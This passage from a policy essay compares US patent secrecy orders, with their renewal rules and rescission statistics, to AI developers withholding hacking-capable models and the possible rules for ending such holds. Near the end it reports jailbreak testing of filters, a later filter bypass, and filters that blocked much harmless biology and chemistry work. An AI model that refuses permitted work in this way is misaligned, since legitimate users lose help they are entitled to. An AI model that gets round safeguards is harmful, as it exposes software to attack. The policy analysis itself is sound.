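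But compensation could also reward companies for building dangerous products. Nobody pays a carmaker for the sales it loses because its brakes fail. If officials blocked a model because it failed a standard that the developer could have known beforehand, the developer should bear the loss. If they blocked it under a secret threshold, or to gain time to repair their own networks, the government should pay at least some of the loss.

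Payment might also make officials more careful, though the history of section 183 gives little reason to expect it. The agency that asked for an order receives the claim, so it has some reason to consider the cost. Yet agencies impose far more orders than they lift. Few inventors file claims, and a claim may arrive long after the official who wanted the order has left. The Treasury also usually pays court judgments from a standing fund, so losing a lawsuit doesn't necessarily reduce the agency's budget.

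With AI, the incentive could become too strong. If a model earned $50 million a day, an 18-day block would cost the developer $900 million in sales. An official who had to compensate the developer for that loss might let a dangerous model through, particularly since the government would owe nothing to the victims of a later cyberattack. A reasonable compromise would be to pay nothing for the first two weeks and then a capped share of the developer's proven losses, from the budget of the department that imposed the block. Officials could then act quickly in an emergency, but they would have to justify a long block to whoever controls their budget.

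The government should also pay when it uses a model that it has blocked for everyone else. Section 183 already applies this principle to inventions. In June, Anthropic instead promised the government help and early access to get its products back on sale.

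## How secrecy orders end and how withheld models are released

The harm from withholding something depends heavily on how long it is withheld. By law, a peacetime secrecy order expires after a year unless renewed, but agencies renew nearly all of them, and at least one inventor died decades before his patents were issued. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, the hold had no end date, but the public could use a model of the same class nine weeks later.

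### The one-year rule

Under section 181 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, a peacetime order lapses after a year unless the agency that asked for it tells the Commissioner of Patents that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Commissioner must then renew it for another year, and the law doesn't limit the number of renewals. During a war, an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and during a national emergency declared by the President, until six months after the emergency ends.

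In principle, a secrecy order on a forgotten invention should expire, but the agency needs only its own judgment to have the order renewed. The Commissioner "shall" renew an order when the agency asks, and "may" rescind one when the agency no longer objects to disclosure.

For decades, the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 freed agencies from having to decide each year whether to renew their secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations found that defence agencies had been forced to reassess their orders only twice, in 1945 and after Congress voted in 1976 to end old emergencies. In the second review, from September 1978 to March 1979, they renewed 3,300 orders. Between 4,100 and 5,100 had been in force over the previous two decades, so the agencies probably gave up at least 800.

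After that, renewal quickly became routine. The Patent Office issued 2,856 renewals in the first nine months of fiscal 1980, fast enough to cover all of the roughly 3,500 orders in force within a year. Agencies' technical staff had to review those orders as well as some 4,000 new applications. Any of the three armed services could request an order, but their joint patent board required all three to approve lifting it. The board's chairman testified that renewal was automatic, without review, for applications so sensitive that even cleared examiners couldn't see them.

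A secrecy order can outlast the reason for it. The Air Force declassified Conductron's radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force for more than four more years. An order also stays in force if the inventor abandons the application, so the current total may include orders on inventions that nobody is still trying to patent.

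### How long the average order lasts

The government began fiscal 2017 with 5,680 secrecy orders in force and rescinded 28 of them, or about 0.5%, during the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If every order had that same chance of ending each year, the average order would last about 203 years (5,680 ÷ 28).

The answer varies greatly by year. The table adds figures from Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008* (2008) and *Number of Secret Inventions Grew Last Year* (2013), and from the Federation's later counts.

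| Fiscal year | In force at the start | Rescinded | Rate | Average duration at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5,002 | 47 | 0.94% | 106 years |
| 2013 | 5,327 | 21 | 0.39% | 254 years |
| 2017 | 5,680 | 28 | 0.49% | 203 years |
| 2018 | 5,784 | 77 | 1.33% | 75 years |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 0 | 0% | No end |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 40 | 0.65% | 154 years |

The government rescinded 81 orders in the five years to 2024, and at that rate an order would last about 370 years on average. It rescinded the same number in fiscal 2006 alone. Hansen's total of 6,543 orders for 2025 came without a count of rescissions, so the calculation can't be extended past 2024.

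These figures overstate how long an order typically lasts, because they are calculated as if all orders were alike. George Davida's order lasted eight weeks and Eugene Clift's lasted seven months. Short orders like these add little to the number in force. Agencies have already renewed most of the orders in force many times, and those orders are the least likely to end.

Agencies also used to lift orders faster. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, whose secrecy orders had ended. If agencies had lifted only 0.5% of orders a year, about 18% would have ended within 40 years. The 2,542 would then have come from more than 14,000 orders, with over 11,000 still in force. At the end of fiscal 2024, only 6,471 orders from all periods were in force.

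So the true average is probably decades rather than centuries. Outsiders can't calculate it properly because the yearly totals don't include the orders' ages. In 1980 the House committee recommended that the Patent Office report the age of every order more than ten years old, which would have helped.

Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* reported that the longest-running secrecy orders date from the early 1940s, and that the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks they almost certainly concern nuclear technology. The end of an order doesn't guarantee a patent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists only six patents granted to formerly secret applications in fiscal 2014 and three in 2015.

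Agencies seem to give up an order most readily when they have to defend it to someone else. Between 1958 and 1980, three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and each time the order ended before the Secretary decided. After the Damnjanovics sued, their orders ended too. A court then dismissed their free speech claim because the harm was in the past, and the government paid them $63,000 to settle the rest of the case. These orders may have been unusually weak, since inventors are more likely to fight weak ones.

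### The mass rescission and the cipher machines

Officials in the Second World War found it very hard to lift secrecy orders one at a time. An agency that wanted to end an order had to send the application back to the three other reviewing agencies, and all of them had to agree, which took two to six months. Gross quotes an official of the time on the "natural tendency" to "play it safe." In one agency's records, Gross found 4,837 secrecy orders but notes of only 311 rescissions.

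On August 30, 1945, days before Japan formally surrendered, the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, met the agencies to discuss a faster way to end secrecy orders. They agreed that every order would end on November 30 unless an agency asked for an exception. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Many wartime orders had ended before the mass rescission, which can explain why accounts give different numbers. The encyclopaedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* says the Patent Office rescinded 6,575 orders, while Gross estimates that it issued about 11,200. Adding the 800 or so exceptions to the 6,575 gives roughly 7,400 orders in force just before the mass rescission, so about 3,800 must have ended earlier. This fits well with the House committee's figure of 8,152 orders in force in June 1945. It also fits with the War Production Board's decision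 to review its 1,700 orders in 1944, which ended nearly all of them by the following September.

The number of orders soon grew again, reaching 3,435 by the summer of 1951 and 6,149 by the end of 1958, close to today's level.

William Friedman, the Army codebreaker, applied for one cipher machine patent in July 1933 and another in October 1936. Both were granted in 2000, about 67 and 64 years later; he had died in 1969. In 1980 the House committee noted that one application from 1933 and two from 1936 had been under secrecy orders since 1947 on behalf of the National Security Agency (NSA). It didn't name the inventors, but the dates match Friedman's.

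The NSA had good reason to be careful at first, because a description of a cipher machine helps anyone trying to read the messages it encrypts. That reason must have been much weaker by the 1990s, when ordinary computers could encrypt messages. Between 1935 and 1964, Congress passed five private laws to compensate government employees or their heirs for secret cryptologic inventions.

In 1945, an agency had to name the inventions it wanted to keep secret, by a deadline that applied to everyone. The NSA needed only to send a notice each year to keep Friedman's machines secret, and until 1979 it didn't have to send one.

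### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to everyone, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could switch to Mythos 5, which Anthropic expected to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

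Anthropic attributed the general release to better safeguards. In April it had said it hoped to offer this level of capability to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and by June it thought they could. Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking when nobody was trying to get around the filters. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help spot attacks spread over many requests.

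Safeguards are the best-documented change, but Anthropic also made the task easier by accepting filters that blocked a lot of harmless work. They caught most biology and chemistry requests, and the company said it had prioritized a safe release as soon as possible over precise filters. As Bloomberg's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates, Anthropic released the rest of the model's abilities but kept withholding the hacking skills that had worried it in April.

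Software repairs probably mattered less to the release. The partners in Project Glasswing had found many flaws by June, but those flaws weren't necessarily fixed, and in its announcement Anthropic didn't make the release depend on any number of repairs.

Rivals' progress is a more plausible influence, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level of hacking ability in April. Still, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's new models led an overall index of AI capability and tests of coding and cybersecurity, so the company was not trying to catch up. No open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability until late August.

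Anthropic also had a strong commercial motive. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, far more than a list of security partners could provide. The lower price suggests the new model was cheaper to run, which would have made a mass release more practical.

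The filters made the release defensible, and commercial pressure probably helps explain why Anthropic didn't test them for longer. The bypass that led to the government's 18-day restrictions became known within days of the release.

### Five rules for ending a hold

Anthropic itself decided when to release a model of this class. The table shows when five other rules would have ended the April 7 hold, or at least forced the company to reconsider it. The durations in the first two rows are only examples.

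| Rule | Effect on the hold |
|---|---|
| Fixed expiry after 30 days | Ends May 7, a month before Anthropic trusted its filters |
| New proof needed for an extension after 60 days | Anthropic must justify the hold by June 6 |
| Named safeguards | Ends June 9 by Anthropic's own judgement, later if outside testers must make no progress towards a general bypass |
| Time for defenders to repair systems | Ends around late August, at the average pace Commey assumes |
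| Review when another model catches up | Review in April for GPT-5.5, or in late August for the open-weight GLM-5.3 |

A **fixed expiry** date is the only rule that works even if everyone forgets about the hold, but a danger may outlast the deadline. Without exceptions, the 1945 rescission would have cleared the way for publishing the atomic bomb patents. Under a 30-day limit, Mythos Preview would have gone on sale without filters that its developer trusted. Waiting also does not fix a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because the model itself was unreliable.

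**Burden of proof.** The 1951 Act already requires an agency to determine each year that secrecy is still necessary, but the rescission figures show that this achieves little when the agency that requested the order makes the decision. In 1945, by contrast, about nine in ten of the remaining orders ended, partly because peace had removed the main reason for secrecy. The agencies also had to choose all at once which orders to keep, for a Commissioner who wanted to clear the backlog. In 1980 the House committee suggested that Congress consider letting the Commissioner refuse an agency's request for an order.

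Someone outside the company could judge each decision to keep withholding an AI model and require new evidence, such as recent test results. Anthropic could have met that standard on June 6 by showing which filters still failed. A company that had stopped thinking about a withheld model would find that standard much harder to meet.

**Named safeguards.** Releasing a model once named safeguards are in place follows the reason for the hold most closely, as long as the condition is specific. Anthropic's condition in April was that safeguards be strong enough, and only Anthropic could say when they were. Outsiders could check a condition such as 1,000 hours of independent testing without a general bypass. Such testing wouldn't catch everything, since Fable 5 had passed a test much like that before Amazon's researchers found their narrower method. The condition also has to be achievable. A company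 that had to prove nobody could ever get around its filters could never release the model.

**Time for repairs.** If protection takes five months on average and attackers find substitutes at the rate implied by the open-weight lag, the chance of success under Commey's formula is about 31% with a nine-week head start and about 55% with a six-month one. By this rule, June would have been early for an unfiltered release. Working filters let defenders keep some of their head start after Fable 5 came out.

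The rule needs a count of repaired flaws, and Anthropic's June announcement didn't include one. It also needs a fixed endpoint, because programmers keep introducing new flaws. A developer could promise to wait until partners had fixed, say, 90% of the serious flaws they found in the first month, which is a better target than making all software safe.

**Review when another model catches up.** Gross describes a similar wartime rule. Officials could lift a secrecy order if the enemy already had comparable technology, but they seldom knew for sure what the enemy had. Outsiders can test AI models much more easily, but "catching up" still has to refer to a particular ability, because a rival model may match the withheld one at hacking and be worse at other tasks.

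Whether a rival model should end a hold also depends on who can use it. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but OpenAI could still monitor its users and block requests. If its arrival had automatically ended Anthropic's hold, the least cautious developer would have set the release date for everyone. An open-weight rival with weak safeguards is a better trigger, but it should prompt a review rather than an automatic release, since the withheld model may be more reliable or easier to use. After GLM-5.3 came out in late August, hospitals still waiting for Mythos 5 had a much stronger case for getting it.

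All five rules assume that the withheld model will still be worth releasing when the hold ends. Mythos Preview wasn't worth releasing, because its replacement did the same work for less money. If each new model gets its own hold period, a developer can withhold a capability indefinitely by training a successor every few months, much as an agency renews a secrecy order every year.

The length of a hold should therefore be counted from when the developer first restricted the capability, even if the model changes. By this measure, Anthropic's hold on its strongest hacking abilities had lasted nearly eight months by early December 2026, although the company had replaced the restricted model several times. If a newer model introduces a new danger, the developer can start a separate hold for that danger.

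Replacing a model also doesn't make its weights harmless. A thief who copied Mythos Preview's weights could still use them to attack software, so Anthropic has to keep guarding the weights or delete them.
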